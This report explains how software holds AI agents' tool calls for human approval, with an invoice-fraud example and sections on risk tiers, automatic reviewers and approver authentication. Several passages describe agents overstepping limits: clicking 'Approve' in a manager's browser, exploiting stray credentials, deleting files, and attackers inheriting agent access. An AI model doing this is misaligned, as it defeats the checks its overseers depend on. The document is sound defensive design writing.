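# Human approval of AI tool use: confirming who approves and how far a sign-off protects

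## What a human approval does when an AI agent asks to use a tool

Human approval of AI tool use is a safeguard in which software holds an AI agent's proposed action until a person allows or refuses it. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools, such as a command shell, a database, an email account or a payment system. An approval step restores some human supervision over agents, which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision" in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

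A tool call is one request by an agent to run a command, read or change data, send something or pay someone. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only produces a structured message with the name of a tool and its arguments, and other software carries out the operation. The result goes back to the model, which then produces another call or a final answer. An approval step comes between the message and the operation.

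Some tools run without leaving time for a person to approve the call. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the customer's application usually learns of such a call only after it has finished. A company that wants a person to approve an action therefore has to check that the action runs where the company's own software can stop it.

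### One approval, step by step

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to process invoices, and a clerk tells it to pay the week's outstanding bills. The agent reads an email that appears to come from a regular supplier and announces a new bank account. It then proposes two tool calls, one to change the supplier's bank details and one to release a $48,000 payment against an open invoice. Both calls are correct if the supplier wrote the email, but if a fraudster wrote it, exactly the same calls send the $48,000 to the fraudster.

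The clerk, together with the agent that acts for the clerk, is the requester. The company's finance manager, who decides, is the reviewer. The message that asks the manager to allow or refuse the payment is the approval request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out the sequence for agents built with its toolkit, and the payment would pass through it like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment. The software finds that the payment tool needs approval, so it records an interruption instead of running the call.
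2. The run stops. The company's application receives a list of the pending calls and a saved state from which the run can continue.
3. The application shows the manager the tool and its arguments, and the manager approves or refuses.
4. The same run resumes from the saved state. The software makes the payment if the manager approved it and drops the call if not.

Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an expense claim that waits up to seven days for a decision, and the same mechanism can wait for months. Somebody also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Cloudflare's example stops with an error and escalates to a manager when the time runs out. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed, which means the action does not run if the review times out or becomes unavailable. An accounts agent that failed open would pay the $48,000 if the finance manager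 did not respond in time.

A refusal ends the tool call but not necessarily the agent's work. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a scheme in which the software sends the model a rejection text, which the developer can write, and the run continues. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, if the user adds a comment to a refusal, the model receives it as the reason and continues the task. A refusal without a comment in the main conversation stops the turn. So a manager who refuses a payment with the note "wrong account" may well see an amended request a minute later, which needs a new decision.

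The pause has to come from the software around the model. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the program enforces the permission rules, while written instructions to the model affect only what the model attempts. An instruction telling the accounts agent to check with finance before paying is therefore not an approval step, however reliably the agent follows it. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the inputs before sending the call. But it doesn't prescribe a particular approval screen, so whoever builds the application has to provide one.

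### What a sign-off releases

People use "approved" to mean that a person may use a restricted AI tool, that an agent has standing permission to use a system, or that a single action may go ahead. These permissions differ greatly in scope.

Vendors approve access to restricted tools. OpenAI reviews applications for trusted access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite. An administrator at an approved organisation then switches the access on for chosen users or projects, and supported models refuse fewer security requests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use. This kind of approval determines who may use a model, but not what that person or an agent then does with it. OpenAI says Daybreak access does not authorise activity on systems that the customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test.

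A standing permission is a rule or credential that lets later tool calls run without a new approval. Granting one often takes no more than a keystroke at the same prompt that asks for approval of a single action. When Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, its prompt offers "Yes", which allows that one command, and "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for every command that starts with the same words. The rule also applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A further option switches to a mode in which a classifier decides. The classifier is an automatic reviewer, a model or rule that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person. OpenAI's toolkit has a comparable setting, "alwaysApprove", which keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run. A finance manager who chose it for a $90 courier bill would also have approved the $48,000 payment later in that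 run without seeing it.

An organisation can also grant an agent standing permissions before any approval prompt appears. The Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a hypothetical case in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the organisation reviews those permissions once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

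Approving a single action grants the least permission, and it is the only kind of approval in which a person is shown the $48,000 payment itself. From here on, this report mainly covers standing permissions and single-action approvals.

### Three conditions for a meaningful approval

The finance manager's approval protects the company if the right person gave it, that person evaluated the action, and the approval covers the action the agent runs. Any of these conditions can fail even when the log records the action as approved.

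Cloudflare's sample code shows how the approver's identity can get lost. Its Approve button passes along the fixed text "admin" as the approver's name, and its list of pending claims gives every requester as "user". These are placeholders, but if a company left them in, nobody could tell from the log whether the finance manager or a clerk had approved a claim. The clerk could approve their own request, or an intruder could do it from the manager's unlocked laptop, and the entry would be the same. Recording a real name is better, but by itself it shows only which account was used. With many agents, the requester and the reviewer are the same person by design. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents send their approval requests to the user who set the task.

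An approval can fail to protect a payment even when the right manager checks it carefully. Suppose the payment call includes the supplier's name and the amount but no account number, because the payment system looks up the account when it pays. On Monday the manager checks the payment against the invoice, sees the correct bank details on file, and approves it. An hour later the agent changes those details, using its standing permission to edit supplier records. The payment then runs and $48,000 goes to the fraudster, although the log shows that the manager approved it for the supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a related fault in systems that check permissions at start-up instead of at each call, which can let an attacker exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

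Logs often contain too little detail to reveal such a mismatch. Cloudflare's sample audit table has columns for the workflow, the decision, who made it, the time and an optional reason, but not for the amount or the payee. An investigator would have to use other records to work out what the approver had agreed to.

The third failure leaves even less trace. The right manager receives a request with the exact new account number in it and approves it in two seconds between meetings. Or the manager reads it, but the screen shows only the new number and has no reminder to phone the supplier on a number the company already had. In Cloudflare's sample, the heading of each pending claim would read $0 because the code fills in a zero instead of the real amount, though the description underneath shows the correct figure. Mitchell and colleagues write that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight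 reliable. They describe users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention. In one large test, reviewers missed most harmful requests.

The remedies have little in common. A hardware key at login helps establish who approved, but it doesn't make a manager check the account number. Good information on the screen doesn't stop the software from swapping the account after the manager clicks approve.

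### Stopping harm and fixing responsibility

Organisations ask for human approval to stop harmful actions before they run and to make a known person answerable for each action. They seldom separate these two reasons. Cloudflare lists both "safety" and "compliance" among its reasons for adding a human step, and Mitchell and colleagues find that the goals of oversight include both preventing harmful operations and ensuring legal compliance.

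Much official writing tends to treat human approval as a way to assign responsibility. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), presents approval checkpoints as the way to make humans "meaningfully accountable" for agents. Booth and colleagues ask, as open questions, how to tie an agent's identity to a human's when a person authorises an action, and how to trace the action back to that authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the comments it received and is still taking more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the centre's newer term for AI).

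An approval can serve either purpose without the other. If the finance manager signs the $48,000 payment with a personal security key but never reads it, the company knows who answers for the loss but still loses the money. Someone on a shared "admin" login may notice that the new account is in a country where the supplier has no office, and refuse. That stops the fraud, though nobody can say afterwards who made the decision. An automatic reviewer can also prevent the loss by blocking the call, without any person making the decision. Anyone who sets up an approval step should decide which purpose it is for, because evidence that it serves one, such as a complete set of signatures, doesn't show that it serves the other.

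### Terms for the parts of an approval step

The remaining terms come from identity management, financial control and research on how people work with automation.

| Term | Meaning | In the supplier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity proofing | Establishing which real person will hold an account or key, before anyone issues it | The company checks the finance manager's passport before it hands over a security key |
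| Authentication | Checking that whoever is acting now controls the account or key that the organisation issued | The manager signs in with the key |
| Step-up authentication | A fresh and stronger authentication that the system demands at the moment of a sensitive action | The manager has to use the key again to approve the new bank details |
| Binding | Making an approval valid for one exact action and nothing else | The approval covers $48,000 to one account number and lapses if a digit changes |
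| Separation of duties | The rule that no one person can both request and approve the same action | The clerk cannot approve the payment |
| Dual authorization | The requirement that two people approve before an action runs | The manager and a director both have to approve |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept what an automated system proposes in place of checking it | The manager assumes that the agent has verified the new account |
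| Approval fatigue | The decline in attention as a reviewer handles more requests | The manager reads the morning's requests and skims the afternoon's |
| Rubber-stamping | Approving as a matter of routine, without examining the request | The manager approves every supplier payment unread |
| Catch rate | The share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse | A manager who refuses 5 of 20 fraudulent changes has a catch rate of 25% |
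| False refusal rate | The share of harmless requests that reviewers refuse | A manager who refuses 10 of 200 genuine changes has a false refusal rate of 5% |
| Seeded request | A harmful-looking request that a tester inserts and that cannot actually run | The security team sends the manager a fake change of bank details |

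## Deciding which actions a person must approve

An agent that works through a week's invoices may make several hundred tool calls, most of which only look something up. If the finance manager had to approve every call, a request to pay $48,000 into a new bank account would arrive among hundreds of requests to open a file. Somebody therefore has to sort the actions in advance into those the software allows, those it sends to a person, and those it blocks.

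According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, the people who design or operate the system should decide which actions a person must approve, and shouldn't delegate that decision to the agent. An agent that decided for itself when to ask for approval would fail to ask whenever it underestimated a risk.

### Sorting actions by risk

The sorting starts with a list of the kinds of action the agent can take. A kind usually has to be narrower than a tool, because one payment tool covers both the $90 courier bill and the $48,000 payment. Each kind then needs an answer to three questions:

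- How much harm would a wrong action do?
- Can the company undo it?
- Can a person realistically check it, in the time available and with the information on the screen?

If the harm would be small and easy to undo, the software can allow the action, and someone can audit a sample afterwards. If the harm would be serious or hard to undo, the action goes to a person for approval, provided they can check it. If nobody could realistically check it, the software should block it, at least until someone breaks it into steps that a person can judge. Without asking whether a person can check the action, the software would send every dangerous action to the reviewer, including those the reviewer has no way to assess.

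For the accounts agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Can a person check it? | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up an invoice | Low | Nothing to undo | Yes | Allow |
| Correct a note on an invoice | Low | Yes | Yes | Allow, audit a sample |
| Email a reminder to a customer | Moderate | No | Yes, in seconds | Send to a person |
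| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Only until the next payment | Yes, by phoning the supplier | Send to a person |
| Pay $48,000 | High | Rarely | Yes, if the request shows the account number | Send to a person |
| Run a 600-line script on the payments database | High | In part | No | Block |
| Read the stored bank password | High | No | Yes, but no task requires it | Block |

Reading can cause harm that is impossible to undo. A company can restore a file an agent has overwritten, but it can't make an agent or an attacker forget a password. The bank details belong with the payments because they determine where the next payment goes. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) warn that some actions are safe individually but dangerous together. Each action therefore needs a score for what it makes possible later.

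Huang and Zhou also say that software should apply blocking rules first, and that these should override all other rules. It should then apply the rules that allow an action and send whatever is left to a person. If the allowing rules came first, a rule that let the agent read everything in the finance folder would also let it read a password file stored there.

### The Dayos tiers

Dayos, a company that automates business software, used the same three questions when it replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The case appears in version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket and used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

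About 60% of tickets are password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent resolves these with the person who raised the ticket, without an engineer, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. Another 30% are moderately severe and only partly reversible, such as updates to the chart of accounts or failed connections between systems. For these, the agent investigates and proposes a fix, and a qualified engineer must approve it before anything runs. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which covers production deployments, security changes and changes to permissions.

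Actions in the lowest tier can do lasting harm, although Dayos counts them as fully reversible. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the agent resets one for an impostor, the impostor can read the account's email long before the next audit. The percentages are based on tickets, not potential harm. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate for any tier, so it shows that a company can sort its work this way, but not how well the sorting protected Dayos.

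The three questions also leave out how likely an error or attack is. IMDA lists factors that raise the likelihood, including a complex task, more freedom for the agent to choose its own steps, and exposure to outside systems. An accounts agent that reads incoming email is easier to manipulate than one that works only from records staff have entered, so the same payment may need approval in the first case but not the second.

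Fixed tiers will miss some cases, so IMDA recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour as well as for high-stakes and irreversible actions. A payment to a familiar supplier for five times the usual sum would count as unusual. IMDA also suggests letting users add their own triggers, such as purchases above a set amount. For actions that no policy covers, IMDA suggests denying by default, whereas Huang and Zhou would send them to a person. Denying by default suits an agent that handles money, but it would probably block too much useful work by a programming agent, which often needs to run new commands.

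### What six national cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious than Dayos. In their May 2026 guidance, they say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly wouldn't let an agent release payments at all.

The agencies nevertheless give detailed advice on human approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and they say an agent should never carry out a high-impact action without prior approval. Their examples are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want the software to quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

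These recommendations are compatible if approval serves as a backstop. An agent with a low-risk job may still attempt something riskier, so the agencies want controls that stop it from doing so on its own. For moderate-stakes actions, they suggest requiring several agents to agree. For high-stakes actions, they also want a person's approval, so that the person is not the only safeguard. The agencies present these measures as best practice and offer no measurements of how much harm they prevent.

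### Reviewer attention as a budget

Each approval request uses some of the attention that the reviewer needs for the others, so sending more actions to a person is not always safer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and warns that saturation can continue unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

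*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests reaches that floor after 65. Turan applied the model to 125 hand-labelled actions of a programming agent. When this reviewer checked all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, although some of them ran with no review.

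The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and no people took part. The 64% figure is also not a target for ordinary work, because two thirds of the actions in the test set needed approval or blocking, a far larger share than on a normal day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose a company's agents make 400 requests a day that could go to a reviewer, and one in 2,000 is harmful, which averages one every five days. Suppose also that the company can identify 20 requests a day that contain 90% of the harmful ones.

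| | Review all 400 | Review the selected 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests that reach the reviewer, per day | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Catch rate | 5% | 17% |
| Harmful requests the reviewer stops, per day | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Days between catches | 100 | 33 |
| Harmful requests that run without review, per day | 0 | 0.02 |

The shorter list stops about three times as much harm with a twentieth of the work. The traffic figures are invented. Using 5% for every request also slightly understates what the long list stops, because the reviewer would do better on the first 50. Using 17% for those raises the long list's total from 0.01 to 0.013 a day, which changes little.

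Reviewing only selected requests can help even if the sorting isn't very good. If reviewers catch 17% of the harmful requests they see in the selection, but only 5% when they review everything, the selection needs to contain only about 30% of the harmful requests to match a full review. This leeway matters because people may disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one called 45 safe, though human reviewers might differ by less or more.

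Sorting makes the check about three times as effective, but the check still stops only 15% of the harmful requests. Other safeguards have to provide most of the protection.

A company can also limit the number of requests directly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, recommends setting in advance how often agents refer actions to people. If requests surge, the agent loses some of its scope or the company must add a second approver. This seems a sensible rule for any approval queue, since a sudden surge may mean that something has gone wrong with the agent.

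### Approving an action, a plan or a rule

A company can also save approvers' attention by asking them to approve more than one action at a time. If the accounts agent has 40 invoices to pay, the finance manager could approve each payment separately, one plan that lists all 40, or a rule that lets the agent pay invoices.

If the manager approves each payment separately, they see the exact account and amount every time but must make 40 decisions. Approving a plan takes one decision and lets the manager see how the payments fit together. Two payments to the same new account stand out more in a list than in separate prompts an hour apart. Users of Claude Code also turn down plans much more often than single commands. But if the plan is only "pay outstanding invoices", the agent can still fill in the wrong account.

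Approving a plan can also change who reviews the actions that follow. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the prompt that Claude Code shows when a plan is ready. One option approves the plan and switches the session to a mode in which a classifier reviews later actions instead of the user, so choosing it also grants a standing permission. Another approves the plan but has the user review each edit.

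A standing permission saves a person the most attention, but they don't see the later actions it covers, so how long it lasts matters a great deal. IMDA reports that in CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent, approval to edit files lasts for one session by default, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. The more powerful permission therefore lasts longer, though CodeBuddy asks again when a command looks suspicious.

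Anthropic published figures on how its own users grant such permissions. As of June 2026:

- 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that allows shell commands without a prompt.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or of those with a rule.
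- 62% had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

A rule that lets an agent run any command for an interpreter is almost unlimited, even though it looks narrow. Python, for example, runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that allows every command starting with "python" also allows the agent to delete or upload files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had a rule of this kind for Codex, the company's programming agent.

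When programming agents misuse files, the harm is often permanent. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of such misuse, and auto-approval played a part in 80 of them. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, users never recovered all their data. These figures don't measure how often auto-approval goes wrong, because people are more likely to report disasters than uneventful sessions.

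Some standing permissions are reasonable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. After three months of correct payments, for example, the accounts agent might pay small invoices to long-standing suppliers without asking. Users who switch off prompts out of annoyance have no such record of the agent's reliability.

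### Isolation, hard limits and undo

If people review only a small share of actions, other controls have to make the rest safe enough to run. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks the agent's commands can reach. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

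A sandbox limits how far damage can spread but doesn't prevent damage inside it. Zhong and colleagues found agents that deleted project files they were allowed to write to, or leaked passwords that the user had shared with the sandbox. They also found sandboxes that blocked legitimate work. The software then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, some users turned the protection off. A company should therefore test a sandbox on the agent's real tasks before relying on it.

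Hard limits apply even if the agent reasons its way around an instruction or loses track of it. IMDA prefers them to written instructions, particularly for higher-risk actions. It gives an example from Terminal 3, a data privacy company, in which an agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that names the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The head of human resources still controls the payroll, but decides only once a month, about a number that a person can judge.

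The accounts agent could have a similar ceiling and a rule against sending money to any account less than ten days old. That rule would stop the $48,000 fraud on the day of the email, even if the finance manager wasn't paying attention.

When an agent's changes can be undone, a person can review the result instead of the request. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The agent works as though the changes were real. At the end, the user sees everything it added, altered or deleted, and either commits the changes or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes were still in the staging area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

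One review at the end takes less attention than a prompt for every command, and the user judges what happened instead of guessing what a command will do. But staging covers only file changes. It can't undo sending an email or leaking a password, so Zhong and colleagues have the filesystem require the user's approval before an agent reads sensitive files. A company can keep payments reversible for a while by delaying them. If it holds all of the day's payments until five o'clock, the finance manager can still cancel one at four.

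### Automatic reviewers

Some actions have to leave the sandbox and can't be undone, and there are still too many of them for a person to examine. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a model review these actions first.

Anthropic's version, called auto mode, is the default in recent releases of Claude Code for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels. Actions that change nothing, such as searching files, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, which judges what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it.

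The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so it judges each action without the agent's arguments for it. By default, it blocks actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or bypass review on shared systems. A user can lift many of these blocks, but Anthropic says the user's message must name the specific action, and the approval normally covers that action once.

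When Codex tries to run an action outside its sandbox, OpenAI's Auto-review has a separate agent assess the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to this reviewer, and all of them would otherwise have interrupted a user. The reviewer denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

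Both systems return control to a person after repeated blocks. In auto mode, the ordinary prompts come back after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier gives no verdict, the action doesn't run. In automated runs with nobody to ask, a blocked action stays blocked. Codex stops a run after repeated denials.

The companies have tested how often these reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. Anthropic has since moved to a newer classifier model. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of similar cases, but these were synthetic, so the two results don't show which product is better. They also caution that Auto-review guarantees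 nothing and does not examine what happens inside the sandbox.

If Anthropic's rates held for the company with 400 requests a day, the classifier would stop a harmful request about every six days, while a person with a short list would stop one every 33 days. The classifier would also block one or two harmless requests a day. On these numbers, an automatic reviewer should come first.

Neither the clerk's instructions nor the agent's tool calls show whether the supplier really changed banks, so the classifier can't tell. The finance manager can find out by phoning the supplier, and has time to do so when only a few requests need approval.

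### Automatic and manual review in production

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

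The comparison has the advantage of covering real users doing real work, but it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. People who work on production systems may prefer manual approval because mistakes there do more damage, and that alone would produce more severe harm in the manual group. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. If the safety systems flag the two kinds of session differently, the measured gap could be too large or too small. Anthropic, which sells the product that did better, doesn't say how many sessions it compared, and a model did the grading.

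The manual group also consisted of ordinary users, many of whom probably clicked through their prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a specialist would do when examining one deployment carefully. Anthropic says that auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

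A team can follow that advice without giving up auto mode. In Claude Code, it can add an "ask" rule for chosen commands, such as those that deploy to production. Those commands then prompt a person for approval even when the classifier handles everything else. Because the rule matches the command as written, the team should also withhold production credentials from the agent until someone has approved the change.

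## Confirming who gave the approval

Sending a new bank account to the finance manager for approval helps only if the finance manager is the person who responds. Before a company can trust a log entry with the manager's name on it, it has to get five steps right:

1. Identity proofing: the company establishes which real person the manager is.
2. Issuing: it gives that person a security key or another authenticator, meaning anything a person uses to prove who they are.
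3. Authentication: the manager proves control of the authenticator when approving.
4. Authorisation: the software checks that this person may approve this action.
5. Withdrawal: the company removes that right when the manager changes jobs.

The main US reference for the first three steps is SP 800-63-4, the *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which NIST (2025) finalised. Private companies don't have to follow it. The guidelines cover only natural persons and don't explicitly address software that calls other systems on a person's behalf. They can therefore help a company decide how sure to be of its finance manager's identity, but they don't set a level of certainty for the accounts agent.

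### Identity proofing and issuing the key

*Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, sets out three identity assurance levels (IALs) for identity proofing. IAL1 gives some assurance that the identity exists and belongs to the applicant. IAL2 requires more evidence and a stricter check that it matches the applicant. At IAL3, a trained staff member meets the applicant in person and collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image.

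The company then has to get the key to the person it checked. If personnel inspects a passport on Monday and IT posts a key on Thursday to an address it received by email, whoever controls that mailbox may receive the key. Handing over the key at the passport check prevents this. It also makes sense to issue a spare at the same time, so that a lost key doesn't lead to an improvised replacement.

Authentication has its own three levels, which NIST words as degrees of confidence that the person logging in controls the authenticator:

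- AAL1 requires only one factor, such as a password.
- AAL2 requires two different factors, and the service must offer a phishing-resistant option, which is one that a fake website can't exploit.
- AAL3 requires phishing resistance, and a private key that can't leave the device that holds it.

The right level depends on how much harm an impostor could do. As a starting point, low harm calls for level 1, moderate harm for level 2 and high harm for level 3. NIST points out that the same identity failure can affect different groups of users differently, and a company can let people use less sensitive functions at a lower level. GSA's *Digital Identity Risk Assessment Playbook* (2025) covers this assessment for US agencies. For the accounts system, the result might be:

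| What the person can do | Harm an impostor could do | Identity proofing | Authentication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See which invoices are still open | Low | IAL1 | AAL1 |
| Prepare payments for someone else to approve | Moderate | IAL2 | AAL2 |
| Approve payments and new bank details | High | IAL3 | AAL3 |

These are judgements about one imaginary company. A firm whose largest payment is $900 could reasonably settle for AAL2 throughout.

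### Why a logged-in session is weak evidence

A strong login proves little about who approves a request hours later. At AAL2, NIST recommends that a session last no more than 24 hours, or one hour without activity. A finance manager who logged in with two factors at 9 a.m. may still have a valid session at 4 p.m. With each click, the browser sends the server the same session data, whoever or whatever made the click.

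An agent that works in the manager's browser can open the approval page and press "Approve", and the server will record the click as the manager's approval. The agent's clicks also count as activity, so the one-hour limit may never take effect. More generally, according to Tech Times, once a session is open, an agent with the user's permissions can start hundreds of consequential actions without further proof of intent.

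NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes the same weakness in agents that run on a user's own computer under the user's account. These agents have broad access and can impersonate the user. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show later that a particular person authorised something, so that they can't credibly deny it.

This can happen even when no attacker controls the agent. If the clerk tells the agent to get the bills paid by Friday and it finds an open approval page, it may treat the page as one more obstacle. NIST warns that even agents with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up stray credentials to gain more access.

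NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. The log can then show that the accounts agent acted for the clerk, and the server can reject any approval that comes from an agent's account. But this doesn't help if the agent is using the manager's browser, because its approval then comes from the manager's account, so the approval has to depend on something the agent can't access.

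The manager shouldn't prove their identity with a static API key, a fixed code that lets one program call another. Anyone who has a copy can use it, and NIST says people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The manager should also never type a password or PIN into a conversation with the agent. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent ask a person for more input through a feature called elicitation, but warns against using it for sensitive information.

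### Step-up authentication

A payment system can require a new login at the moment of a risky action. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) sets out the internet standard for this, RFC 9470. The standard builds on OAuth, a widely used framework in which a program presents an access token, a kind of digital pass, instead of the user's password.

The program sends its request with the token it already has. If the authentication behind that token is too weak or too old, the payment system refuses the request and returns its requirements. The "acr_values" field lists the acceptable kinds of authentication, and "max_age" sets how many seconds may have passed since the user last actively authenticated. The program sends the user to the login server, which authenticates them and issues a new token. The program then repeats its request with the new token.

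The age limit matters because tokens often stay valid long after the user authenticates. In the standard's sample token, the user authenticated two seconds before the server issued it, and the token stays valid for 2,800 seconds, or almost 47 minutes. A payment system that checked only whether the token was valid would accept it long after the manager had left the room. With a "max_age" of 60, the system would require a new authentication after a minute. Renewing a token doesn't change the recorded time of authentication, so an agent can't use renewal to make an old login look recent.

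The standard lets each company decide which requests need a step-up and which methods are good enough. If the company accepts a password saved in the browser, an agent in that browser can log in again without the manager. The basic flow also authenticates whoever is using the requesting program. In the accounts department that is the clerk, so the software needs another way to reach the finance manager.

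### Passkeys with a fingerprint or PIN

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that a device creates for one website. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays with the user. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the public key. The signature also covers the website's address, so a fake site couldn't use a signature it obtained to log in to the real site.

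The device also reports whether it checked a fingerprint, face or PIN, or registered only a touch, which shows just that somebody was there. For approvals, the server should require a fingerprint, face or PIN check and confirm that the device's response reports one. Otherwise, a colleague who finds the manager's key in an unattended laptop could approve the $48,000 payment by touching it.

An agent can click a button that starts a passkey check, but it can't supply a fingerprint. A PIN protects less if the approver types it on a computer the agent controls, because the agent might record it. Some password managers store passkeys in software and, once unlocked, may use them after a single click, which an agent in the same browser could make. For high-risk approvals, the passkey should therefore be stored on a security key or phone that the agent can't control.

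SP 800-63-4 now accepts synced passkeys, which a cloud service copies between a person's devices. They are convenient if a phone breaks, but anyone who takes over the cloud account may get the passkey too. They don't qualify for AAL3, because the private key leaves the device.

### Asking on a separate device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets software request authentication from someone who isn't using it. The software identifies the person to the login server and can add a short message. The server contacts that person on a device they registered earlier, often a phone, and gives the software a reference number for the request. After the person responds, the software either uses that number to collect the result or receives it automatically.

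CIBA lets the clerk's agent start a request, which the finance manager approves or rejects on their own phone, so the clerk's browser has no "Approve" button for the agent to press. This separation is weaker if the manager's phone mirrors its screen or notifications to a laptop where an agent is running.

Software that can contact someone at any time can also pester them. CIBA has an optional safeguard, a secret code that the user must give the requesting software before it can trigger a prompt. This works well when a customer is standing at a shop counter, but badly for an agent that raises requests by itself, because the agent would have to store the code. Limiting how many prompts each agent can send is more practical.

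### Who may approve, and for how long

Authentication shows which account responded, but the software still has to check whether the manager may approve this payment. That can depend on the manager's role, the amount, the supplier and whether the manager made the request. The payment system should apply these rules on its own server or use a separate policy service, so that the agent can't alter them. *Back to the Future* points to AuthZEN, a specification that gives software a standard way to request such decisions from a policy service.

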